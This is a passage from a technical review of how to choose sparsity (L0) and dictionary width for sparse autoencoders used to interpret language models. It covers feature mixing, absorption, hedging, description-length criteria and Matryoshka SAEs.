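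Even the downstream loss can favour a larger or smaller $k$, depending on which latent values are used. With the real values, a larger $k$ reconstructs activations more accurately and gives better predictions. But when Gao and colleagues replaced the real values with those predicted by the token patterns, sparser SAEs gave better predictions. Researchers could therefore reasonably choose different settings depending on whether they want to preserve the model's behaviour or explain it with simple patterns.

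### The contrastive and sort evaluations

Anthropic then developed two tests of interpretability and described them in the August 2024 issue of its *Circuits Updates*. In both, Claude uses texts on which a latent fires strongly to predict where else the latent will fire. Miller-Lynch summarises the steps in *Circuit Tracing*, a set of slides on a later Anthropic paper that reused both tests.

The sort evaluation asks which of two latents fires on a text:

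1. Pick two latents at random.
2. Collect the texts that activate each one most strongly.
3. Show both sets to Claude.
4. Show Claude a new text and ask which of the two latents it activates more.

Random guessing would score 50%. A latent that fires on several unrelated kinds of text should lower the score, because its strongest examples may not resemble the new text. Anthropic also wanted to know whether Claude could distinguish latents with similar meanings. The version that picks two latents at random is probably a weak test of this, because two random latents out of about 260,000 will seldom be closely related.

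The contrastive evaluation asks which of two similar sentences activates a latent:

1. Take a concept from a list of about a hundred, such as photosynthesis, sarcasm or the number 7.
2. Have a language model write one sentence that involves the concept and another that is as similar as possible without it.
3. Find the latents that fire on only one of the two sentences.
4. For each of these latents, show Claude the texts that activate it most, together with the two sentences.
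5. Ask which sentence activated it.

This test is meant to catch latents whose apparent meaning is too broad. A latent that seems to mean "flower" may fire on a description of one flower but not another. Anthropic scored it both as the share of correct answers and as an average that gave more weight to strong firings.

### How Anthropic chose its metrics

The team had to decide which of many possible versions of these tests to trust. It trained standard L1 SAEs on a medium-sized language model, varied the width or the amount of training, and plotted each metric against the loss on evaluation data. The team had a "strong prior" from earlier experiments that a lower loss meant better latents, so it kept three metrics that tended to improve as the loss fell: the sort evaluation on random pairs and the two scores from the contrastive evaluation.

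This procedure can show that a metric is sensitive enough to detect differences that also appear in the loss. A score based on Claude's guesses could easily have been too noisy for that. But the procedure can't test whether the loss is a good guide to interpretability, because it assumes that the loss is one. If the loss kept improving beyond some width while the latents became less interpretable, a metric that correctly detected this would disagree with the loss, and the team would have had reason to reject that metric. The agreement of the three chosen metrics with the loss is therefore weak evidence that the loss is a good guide.

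Anthropic next used the metrics to compare six types of SAE. Other researchers had proposed new types that gave a lower L0 at the same reconstruction error, but the team suspected this might be only because the new types optimised L0 more directly. To check, the team needed a separate measure of interpretability. At a given reconstruction error, the newer types scored better than standard L1 SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues later cited the comparison for this result and for the finding that most of the newer types performed about equally well.

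The team chose its metrics using only standard SAEs, so the newer types might not have scored better. That they did is some evidence that they are more interpretable in the sense these tests measure. Anthropic also took the result as validating its method of analysis, which is harder to justify. The scores can support the metrics only if there is some reason besides those metrics to think the newer types are better.

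The team had checked the metrics against the loss across widths and amounts of training, but in the comparison it kept both fixed and varied the sparsity coefficient. It could not have used the loss to check the metrics across coefficients, since losses at different coefficients are not comparable. The metrics might still work across coefficients, but their agreement with the loss does not directly test this. Anthropic cautioned that the tests measured only one notion of interpretability and probably could not resolve the small differences between the newer types. It suggested choosing among those by other properties, such as ease of use.

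Another problem with the evidence about training length is that the shorter "runs" were checkpoints saved during the full run of 400 million tokens. Under the recipe Anthropic had published in April, the learning rate falls to zero over the last 20% of training to let the weights settle. If this run followed that recipe, a checkpoint at 200 million tokens was saved before the decay began, whereas a separate run planned for 200 million tokens would have included it. The final SAE would then differ from the earlier checkpoints both in how much data it had seen and in whether its learning rate had decayed.

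The checkpoint at 32 million tokens was often an outlier, and the team thought it was probably unusual in many ways. In the April recipe, the sparsity penalty rises from zero to full strength over the first 5% of training, or 20 million tokens here, so this checkpoint would have had only 12 million tokens of training at the full penalty. Its high loss and low scores could make a metric appear to follow the loss more closely than it does among SAEs that someone might use in practice.

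## How many latents should fire at once

Since the training loss can't be used to choose L0, most researchers trained SAEs at several values and treated the choice as a trade-off between a simple description and an accurate one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue instead that L0 has a correct value, the average number of features active in the model, and that an SAE trained with a lower L0 learns the wrong directions. If they are right, lowering L0 to get a simpler description produces latents that blend several features.

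### Synthetic data with a known L0

In their smaller experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used five orthogonal features. Each was present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One feature tended to appear with each of the other four, and there were no other correlations. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly.

They then trained an SAE with an L0 of 1.8. They started it from the correct dictionary, so a bad starting point could not explain any errors. The latents for the other four features each picked up some of A, but none of one another. When A tended to be absent while the others were present, the same latents picked up a negative amount of A. When the features were uncorrelated, the latents did not mix them. The mixing grew as L0 fell, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features.

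Negative mixing could be common in language, because most pairs of concepts seldom appear together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter" only because texts about one rarely mention the other.

Their larger experiment had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random positive and negative correlations and a true L0 of 11. When the SAE's L0 was also 11, it again learned every feature. At 5, every latent was wrong to some degree, and those for the most common features were the worst. At 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct. An L0 that is too high probably causes errors for a different reason: the SAE can use the extra active latents to reconstruct the data well in several ways, and nothing in the loss favours the correct one.

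Starting with L0 too low also did lasting harm. An SAE whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 during training still had many wrong latents at the end, while one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 learned the correct features. Some training recipes already lower L0 towards its final value. In Anthropic's January 2025 recipe, roughly 10,000 latents fire on each input at the start, and the sparsity penalty rises from zero throughout training.

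Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried a version of that recipe on the same synthetic data and found that L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of sparsity coefficients. If L0 also hardly changes over some range of coefficients on a real model, that L0 might be the right one. Such a range would be similar to the flat stretch that the Conjecture team looked for in 2022, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report it only for synthetic data.

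### Why training moves away from the correct dictionary

To see why the SAE with an L0 of 5 had gone wrong, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a correct SAE by hand from the true features, also limited to five active latents. On 100,000 inputs, the trained SAE had an MSE of 2.73 and the correct one had 4.88. The correct SAE has to leave out about six of the eleven active features, and each omission adds about 0.8 to its MSE. The trained SAE has a lower error because each of its five active latents includes parts of other features that are likely to be present.

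An invented example with two features shows the effect. They are at right angles, each has strength 1, they fire together on 30% of inputs, and each fires alone on 10%. The SAE has two latents but may use only one per input. Tilt each latent away from its own feature and towards the other by an angle $t$. When both features fire, the activation has a squared length of 2, and one latent captures $(\cos t + \sin t)^2 = 1 + \sin 2t$ of it, which leaves an error of $1 - \sin 2t$. When one feature fires alone, the error is $\sin^2 t$. The average over all inputs is

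$$0.3\,(1 - \sin 2t) + 0.2\,\sin^2 t$$

| Tilt | Error, both features | Error, one feature | Average error | Cosine similarity of the latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (correct) | 1 | 0 | 0.300 | 0 |
| 20° | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.131 | 0.64 |
| 36° | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.084 | 0.95 |
| 45° | 0 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 1 |

The best tilt is about 36 degrees, where the error is less than a third of the correct dictionary's. At that angle the two latents point in nearly the same direction, and each mostly represents both features being active at once.

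Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove two theorems about SAEs that let too few latents fire. The first shows that with two features and a limit of one active latent, the dictionary with the lowest error mixes the features if they ever occur together. The second extends the result to TopK SAEs with any number of features. If some inputs contain more than $k$ features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so gradient descent that starts there will move away from it.

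This happens because a slight tilt removes more error than it adds. In the example, tilting by a small angle $t$ (in radians) reduces the error by about $0.6t$ on the inputs with both features and increases it by about $0.2t^2$ on the others. At $t = 0.01$, the reduction is 0.006 and the increase is 0.00002.

The second theorem's condition applies to individual inputs, not to the average. In the example, the average number of active features is only 0.8, but 30% of inputs have two, so one latent per input is not enough. A BatchTopK SAE with an average L0 of 0.8 could use two latents on those inputs and none on the empty ones, and then the correct dictionary would have no error. A TopK SAE uses the same number of latents on every input, so the theorem implies that it will mix features even when $k$ equals the true average, as long as the number of active features varies. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso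 expect their BatchTopK results to apply to TopK as well but did not test this, and their theorem suggests that TopK could be worse.

The theorems predict positive mixing between any two features that sometimes occur together. In the experiments, the mixing had the same sign as the correlation between the features, and uncorrelated features did not mix. The results probably differ because the theorems leave out the SAE's learned offsets. An offset can supply the average amount of a feature that the latents miss, so mixing that feature into the latents helps only with the part that depends on which other features are present.

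### The plot of sparsity against reconstruction

Researchers usually compare types of SAE by plotting reconstruction error against L0, with one curve for each type. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a large release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses such plots and places the ideal SAE towards the bottom-left corner, where few latents fire and reconstruction error is low.

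On the synthetic data with 50 features, this rule picks the wrong SAE. When L0 is below its true value of 11, the trained SAEs have lower error than the correct dictionary. This is true even at an L0 of 1, where the trained latents are almost unrelated to the true features. A training method that always found the true features would therefore look worse than the trained SAEs on a plot that covered only low values of L0.

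The fault appears only below the true L0, which is unknown for a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed it for MSE, but Lieberum and colleagues mainly used the rise in downstream loss. The correct dictionary would plausibly score worse on that measure too, since it drops whole features that the mixed one partly keeps, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not show this.

### Overlap between latents as a test

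Mixing leaves a trace in the dictionary. If many latents contain a bit of the same feature, their directions overlap more than they should. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose to train SAEs at a range of L0 values and compare the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, and $n$ is the number of latents. The two-feature example has only one pair of latents, so $c_{\text{dec}}$ is 0 for the correct dictionary and about 0.95 for the incorrect one with the lowest MSE. Choosing the dictionary with the lower $c_{\text{dec}}$ therefore gives the correct one.

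On the data with 50 features, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11, averaged over five seeds. It was still lowest near the true L0 when the features were placed in only 40 dimensions, which made them overlap.

In a real model, chance overlap between latents can hide light mixing, so the test will probably catch heavy mixing but miss mild cases. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream have an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.0166. Suppose all latents are random directions except for one shared feature mixed into each. If every latent has a cosine similarity of 0.05 with that feature, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises only to about 0.0167. With a similarity of 0.2, it rises to about 0.040.

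A low $c_{\text{dec}}$ also doesn't prove correctness, because a model may well give related concepts similar directions. A dictionary that matched those directions would then have a higher $c_{\text{dec}}$ than one whose latents were spread evenly.

### Results on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on both models, using 500 million tokens and three seeds for each L0. They compared $c_{\text{dec}}$ with sparse probing on more than 100 labelled tasks.

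On layer 7 of the Llama model, the curve looked like the synthetic one, with a clear minimum. On layer 5 of the Gemma model, overlap rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a long range above that, with the minimum somewhere in the flat part. Both curves had an elbow at an L0 of about 200, below which overlap climbed. Sparse probing also worked best at an L0 of about 200.

That agreement is the main evidence that the synthetic results carry over to language models. Probing doesn't use the dictionary's geometry, so the two measures could easily have disagreed. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the elbow for Gemma's layer 5, even though the minimum marked the true L0 in the synthetic data. Someone without probing results would have had less reason to choose the elbow. They acknowledge that the test is better at ruling out values that are clearly too low than at finding the best one.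 They think it would be most useful in fields such as biology, where researchers may have no labelled concepts to probe for, but those researchers would then have nothing to help them choose between the elbow and the minimum.

Other results also support a higher L0 than many researchers use. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, probes seemed to work better on SAEs with more active latents, while width hardly mattered. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes two BatchTopK SAEs for Qwen3-8B, each trained on a small random sample of data. The one with an L0 of 170 scored 0.738 on probing with a single latent, against 0.703 for the one with an L0 of 86. Their automated interpretability scores were almost the same (0.854 and 0.852), so by this measure, doubling the number of active latents did not make individual latents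 harder to describe.

### Too high for some latents and too low for others

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also looked for mixing on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B by projecting activations onto each latent's direction and plotting how often each value occurred. Most values should be close to zero if the latent represents a single feature that is usually absent, and should spread out on both sides of zero if it mixes many features.

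The spread was wide at L0s of 10 and 2,000, and much narrower at 200. It was narrower still at 750, but a second hump of large positive values appeared. They suspect that some latents had become cleaner while others had started to mix features, which would make 750 too low for the first group and too high for the second.

This complicates the idea of one correct L0. BatchTopK SAEs apply the same cutoff to every latent, although features may differ in how strong they must be to count as present. JumpReLU SAEs have a separate threshold for each latent, and in the same layer they did much better than BatchTopK at probing when L0 was high. Their overlap also rose less, and was lowest at an L0 of about 250 to 300, compared with about 200 for BatchTopK. Setting L0 too high therefore seems to do fairly little harm with JumpReLU.

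Two proposals are meant to avoid fixing L0 in advance. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, Approximate Feature Activation (AFA) SAEs, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2025, set the number of active latents separately for each input. The method relies on the assumption that the features are almost at right angles. If they are, the squared strengths of the active features should add up to the squared length of the activation, so the SAE adds latents until the two roughly match. For an activation of length 5, latents with strengths 4 and 3 are enough, since 16 + 9 = 25. AFA SAEs still have an extra coefficient in the loss that may affect L0, and they tend to have far more active latents than researchers usually consider practical.

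Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried to adjust L0 during training. Their method starts with L0 too high, checks every 100 steps how $c_{\text{dec}}$ has responded to the last change, and lowers L0 slightly where the curve is flat. It worked very well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models, because overlap responds to a change in L0 only after many steps and the method easily overshoots. The method also adds several new settings, which limits its usefulness for choosing L0.

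### L0 in released SAEs

Few researchers train their own SAEs for a large model, so those who release them largely determine which L0 everyone else uses. Lieberum and colleagues released more than 2,000 SAEs, with several levels of sparsity for each layer and width, and noted that there was no consensus on how to measure an SAE's quality. For each layer and width, the SAELens software library labels the SAE with an L0 closest to 100 as "canonical". This convention makes layers easy to compare, but it does not estimate how many features are active.

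Users can also pick much sparser SAEs. *HalluSAE* (2026), a method for detecting when a language model makes things up, uses Gemma Scope SAEs with an L0 between 25 and 42.

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) replaced the usual sparsity penalty with one that pulls L0 towards a chosen target. Their plots for Gemma 3 1B show that SAEs with a higher L0 reconstruct better, with little effect on interpretability scores. Yet in *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the model card for one part of the release, Google recommends a "medium" L0 of 30 to 60 for most tasks.

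Releases from 2026 vary more. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) offers TopK SAEs for seven Qwen models with $k$ set to 50 or 100, and doesn't explain these values. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 80 and 160. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) used 192, close to the value Chanin and Garriga-Alonso favour, but kept its software's default settings except where stated.

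| Source | Model | L0 |
|---|---|---|
| *HalluSAE*, using Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B | 25–42 |
| McDougall and colleagues, every layer | Gemma 3 | 10, 100 |
| McDougall and colleagues, four layers per model | Gemma 3 | 10, 50, 150 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3, Qwen3.5 | 50, 100 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3, instruction-tuned | 80, 160 |
| *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* | Qwen3 0.6B and 4B | 192 |

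Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is 200 to 250. Most of the open SAEs they found through the website Neuronpedia had an L0 below 100, and they conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse. They have good evidence for that layer, but they are extrapolating to other models from a few layers of two small ones, and the right L0 could differ with the layer, the training text and the width. Still, the values in the table are mostly round numbers, and it is very unlikely that 50 or 100 suits every layer of seven different models.

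### What a low L0 distorts

The most direct damage is to the meaning of individual latents. A latent named after French poetry may well fire on French poetry even if its direction contains parts of twenty other features. The name would then correctly describe when the latent fires but not what it adds to the reconstruction.

The same problem affects comparisons between types of SAE. When Bussmann and colleagues compared SAEs at an L0 of 16, 32 or 64, reconstruction error couldn't show whether an SAE with lower error had a better dictionary or one that exploited correlations more effectively.

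Steering adds a latent's direction to the model's activations to change what the model does. If the direction mixes correlated features, steering switches on several concepts at once, possibly in combinations that never occurred in training, such as a token that is a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish. A negative amount of a feature may not correspond to anything. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this helps explain why steering with SAEs has often given disappointing results, but they ran no steering experiments.

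Steering with fairly sparse SAEs sometimes works. *Qwen-Scope* describes a model that answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, and suppressing one latent for Chinese text fixed this. He and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B towards refusing requests with a latent from an SAE whose L0 was 80. On one set of test prompts, refusals of unsafe requests rose from 69% to 95%, and refusals of safe ones rose from 3% to 52%. They wanted the model to refuse both, so the second increase is not evidence that the latent mixes features. More troubling, adding a randomly chosen latent instead cut refusals of unsafe requests to 2%. That could be because the latents mix features, or simply because a strong push in almost any direction disrupts the model. Steering with SAEs of different L0 on the same layer, at matched strength, would help to distinguish these explanations.

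### Whether a true L0 exists

The argument relies on the linear representation hypothesis, and some of what models represent doesn't fit it. Engels and colleagues found that language models can arrange the days of the week in a circle. An SAE could represent seven points on a circle with seven latents, using one for each day. It could also use four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, and combine two of them for most days. Both reconstruct the points exactly, but the first has an L0 of 1 and the second an L0 close to 2. It makes little sense to ask which L0 is the true one, because the model has one circular feature and neither dictionary contains it.

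Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied only features that fit the assumption, and reply that SAEs fail even then. This is a fair defence of their warning about low L0, which requires only that many features roughly fit the assumption. It is a weaker defence of the idea that each layer has one correct L0. Using the true L0 also doesn't guarantee finding the true features, since SAEs on other synthetic data have missed most of them.

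The best L0 also depends on the width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for the 50 synthetic features, overlap was lowest at an L0 of about 7.6 instead of 11. That is the average number active among the 25 most common features. Even at that L0 the latents mixed features, because having too few latents causes mixing for much the same reason as having too few active at once.

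## How wide the dictionary should be

Researchers often set the width as a multiple of the number of dimensions in the activations. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses a multiple of four and tunes only the sparsity. *Med-SegLens* (2026), which studies models that segment medical images, compares multiples of 8, 16 and 32 and chooses 16, because the narrowest dictionary had vague latents and the widest had many dead ones. Shi and colleagues stress that the width is a setting, not an estimate of how many features the model has.

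As the scaling law for GPT-4 implied, reconstruction error can't determine how wide the dictionary should be. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and the error fell with each increase in width.

An L1 penalty also favours extra latents. Suppose two latents at right angles reconstruct an activation with values of 3 and 4, giving an L1 norm of 7. A single latent pointing in the activation's direction would reconstruct it with a value of only 5. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) uses this argument to show that, if the dictionary is wide enough, giving every data point its own latent minimises the loss.

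### Splitting and absorption

The mildest effect of extra width is feature splitting, in which several specific latents replace a general one. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, that became three in a wider dictionary, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found separate latents for tokens starting with "l" and with "L" in a Gemma Scope SAE. This does little harm, because the two latents together still cover the concept.

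Absorption is worse, because the general latent survives but fails to fire on some of the words it should cover. In another Gemma Scope SAE, with about 16,000 latents, one latent fires on most words starting with S but not on "short". A latent for "short" fires instead. Its direction contains only about a fifth as much of "starts with S" as the general latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that feature. Switching off the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short", but had no significant effect when Chanin and colleagues first removed the "starts with S" part of its direction.

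The sparsity penalty favors this error. Suppose that "short" and "starts with S" are features at right angles, each with strength 1. A correct dictionary uses two latents on the word "short", with an L1 penalty of 2. If the "short" latent instead points along the sum of the two features, it can reconstruct the same activation alone with a value of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a lower penalty as long as the "starts with S" latent does not fire. In synthetic data with four features, an SAE learned all four when they fired independently, but it made this error when one feature fired only in the presence of another.

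Chanin and colleagues measured absorption by finding words whose first letter a linear probe could read from the activations even though none of the SAE's latents for that letter were active. They counted a word only if one other latent clearly supplied the letter, so the measure misses cases in which several latents supply it together. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in wider SAEs and at lower L0. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40.

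Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found a similar decline that isn't limited to spelling. They showed a language model texts on which a latent fires, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how often the latent fired on those. In Gemma Scope, latents fired on an average of 92% to 94% of the new texts in SAEs with 65,000 latents, but 85% to 87% in those with a million. The new texts seem to be a fair test, because human judges rated 79% of those that failed to activate the latent "indistinguishable" from the originals, against 83% for texts that had activated it. However, the test excludes rare latents and those that need a long context, which removed 51% of the latents at the smaller width and 79% at the larger, so the real gap could be bigger or smaller.

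### Invented combinations

Sparsity can also favour latents for combinations of unrelated features, as Demian Till argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (2024). Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. If the dictionary instead has nine latents, one for each combination, only one needs to be active, but the dictionary then has a latent for "red triangle" and none for red.

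A test of this can easily go wrong, even with synthetic data. After publishing *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, one of its authors agreed with a critic that the real features in the first dataset were not the intended ones, so the SAE's supposed combinations were not combinations.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A narrow dictionary makes these errors less likely, but it mixes correlated features much as a low L0 does. When a feature has no latent of its own, part of it ends up in the latent for a correlated feature. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging.

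In their simplest experiment, the SAE has one latent and the data has two features at right angles. Feature A is present on 25% of inputs, and feature B on a fifth of those and nowhere else. So A occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with B on 5%. If the latent tilts from A towards B by an angle $t$, the average error, ignoring the SAE's offsets, is

$$0.2\,\sin^2 t + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2t)$$

A latent that represents only A has an error of 0.050. Tilting it 13 degrees toward B, so that it contains 0.24 times as much of B as of A, gives the lowest error, about 0.038. The trained SAE learned a ratio of about a quarter. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't prevent this mixing, because B occurs only with A, so the mixed latent fires no more often than a correct one. As with a low L0, the mixing is negative if the two features tend not to occur together.

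Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso looked for hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing training. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, that part should disappear from the old one. They measured hedging as the change in the old latents' directions along the new ones, minus the change along random directions. They tried widths from 128 to 65,536 on Gemma 2 2B. Hedging was far higher at widths of 4,096 and below, and it was still above zero at 65,536. They also varied L0 from about 5 to 200. Very low values increased hedging in BatchTopK SAEs, but by much less than a narrow dictionary did.

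Hedging changes a latent's encoder and decoder directions in the same way. A mismatch between them is a sign of absorption, which changes when the general latent fires but not its decoder direction. Later work can confuse the two errors. *HiPACE* (2026), a study of absorption, describes hedging as a mismatch between the two directions and rules it out because their median cosine similarity is 0.94, but close alignment is no evidence against hedging.

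Changing the width therefore can't remove both errors. A narrower dictionary has less absorption and more hedging, and a wider one has the reverse.

### Choosing by description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the SAE that describes the activations in the fewest bits. This resembles the total-information measure that Bricken and colleagues found unsatisfactory, except that it compares only SAEs with the same reconstruction error. For an SAE with $n$ latents, the description of one token takes at most about

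$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 n)$$

bits, where $B$ is the number of bits needed for one latent's value and $\log_2 n$ is the number needed to identify the latent. A wider dictionary makes each active latent more expensive to identify, but it may need fewer of them.

Ayonrinde and colleagues compare description lengths for GPT-2, using 7 bits per value. An SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 needs 65 × (7 + 14.6), or 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 raw activations takes 5,376 bits. For a dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, they give 13,993 bits. That figure seems to be a slip. Identifying one such latent takes 1,999 bits, and the formula adds 7 bits for its value, which gives 2,006, but 13,993 is 7 × 1,999. With the corrected figure, the ordinary SAE still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin, and it is the only one of the three that loses information.

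The formula can't be used on SAEs with different errors. Applying it to some of Leask and colleagues' SAEs, again with 7 bits per value, shows why:

| Latents | L0 | MSE | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 584 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 788 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 904 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 958 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 1,035 |

The narrowest SAE has the shortest description and the widest has the lowest error, so the bits alone would always favour a small, inaccurate dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues avoid this as follows:

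1. Fix the largest acceptable error.
2. Train SAEs of many widths, with L0 adjusted so that each has about that error.
3. Round the latents' values as coarsely as the error limit allows.
4. Compute the description length from how often each latent takes each value.
5. Pick the SAE with the shortest description.

The second step takes a lot of compute, because it takes several runs at each width to reach the same error. In the first step, the researcher has to choose the error limit, and a different limit might well lead to a different width.

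Ayonrinde and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits. The narrowest dictionaries learned small fragments of digits, and the widest learned nearly whole digits. The shortest description came from a width in between, whose latents looked like pen strokes. The result is sensible, but they judged it by eye and did not run the procedure on a language model. They also noticed that dead latents began to increase at about the width where the description began to lengthen. The Conjecture team would have expected this, but Ayonrinde and colleagues didn't test it systematically.

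Description length can also penalise invented combinations, but only when these are rare. Suppose that "red" and "triangle" are each present on 10% of inputs. Describing them with two latents takes 0.94 bits per input. A dictionary could instead use three latents, for red without a triangle, a triangle that isn't red, and red triangles. If the two features are independent, the third latent lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19 but raises the description length to 0.95 bits. If they occur together on 8% of inputs, the third latent lowers the description length to 0.69 bits, so minimising description length would favour the combination. A model could still represent red and triangle separately, and then the shortest description would give the wrong features.

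### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues asked whether any width gives a dictionary that is both complete and made of basic units. They first compared dictionaries by stitching, or inserting a latent from a wider SAE into a narrower one. If the error falls, the latent represents something the narrower SAE missed. The error rises when the narrower SAE already represents that information, because the stitched SAE counts it twice.

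Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so one study of GPT-2 SAEs counted a latent as new if its cosine similarity with every latent in the narrower SAE was below 0.7. In one SAE, 657 of the 1,536 latents were new compared with an SAE half as wide. One new latent fired on "make sure", and the narrower SAE's error was especially high on the texts where it fired. The new latents reduced the error and did not merely describe the same information more sparsely, which is good evidence that the narrower dictionary was incomplete.

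"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether wide dictionaries contain basic units by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four to rebuild each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

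The parts are meaningful, but that doesn't prove the Einstein latent is wrong. A model could have a feature for Einstein whose direction lies near those for science and German because the concepts are related. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and someone had to choose its width and sparsity too.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a unique, complete dictionary of basic units, and that researchers should try several widths on their own task. The stitching results show that the narrow dictionaries they tested are incomplete. The argument that no larger width is the right one is weaker, because it depends on treating the meta-SAE's parts as more basic than the latents.

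### Many latents for one feature

Extra latents can lower the loss without representing new features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, consider features that vary continuously, such as a position on a circle. An SAE can divide the circle among more and more latents, each covering a shorter arc, and its loss falls slightly each time. If the feature is common, this can lower the loss more than learning a rare feature would.

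One model of how an SAE allocates its latents uses two rates. The frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a continuous feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when the SAE uses $n$ latents for it. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, latents accumulate on the common continuous features, and the share of latents that find new features shrinks towards zero as the dictionary widens. In one simulation, a single continuous feature took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

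Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in real models. Firing rates in Gemma Scope suggest an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, and SAEs trained on the surfaces of spheres with 6 to 8 dimensions had a $\beta$ of only about 0.05. Together, these values would fall in the bad case. But when the feature's strength also varied, as it probably does in language models, extra latents stopped helping after about two per dimension. They also found few near-duplicate directions in Gemma Scope, so the problem is probably not severe there. Still, a smoothly falling loss like the one Anthropic used to plan its SAEs is not enough to show that wider dictionaries are finding new features.

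### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues try to get several widths from one SAE. Their Matryoshka SAE, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls, must rebuild each activation using only its first 2,048 latents, then its first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. The training loss adds up the errors:

$$\sum_{m} \|h - \hat h_m\|^2$$

where $\hat h_m$ is the copy made from the first $m$ latents. This discourages absorption. If "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 latents and "short" is not, silencing the general latent on "short" increases the error of the smallest dictionary.

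At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost all the team's measures, while other types often got worse. However, they had no clear advantage on models trained on board games, where researchers know many of the features in advance.

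The small inner dictionaries are prone to hedging because they are narrow, so Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso gave them less weight in the loss. Setting each one's weight to about 0.75 times that of the next larger dictionary gave better sparse probing results than either a standard Matryoshka SAE or an ordinary one, though one test of removing unwanted concepts favoured higher weights. The trainer has to choose the inner widths and their weights as well as the total width. Tian and colleagues found that Matryoshka latents, like those of the other SAEs, fired less reliably on similar texts as the dictionary grew. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nesting also doesn't guarantee the same latents at another level of sparsity.

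### Width and claims about the model

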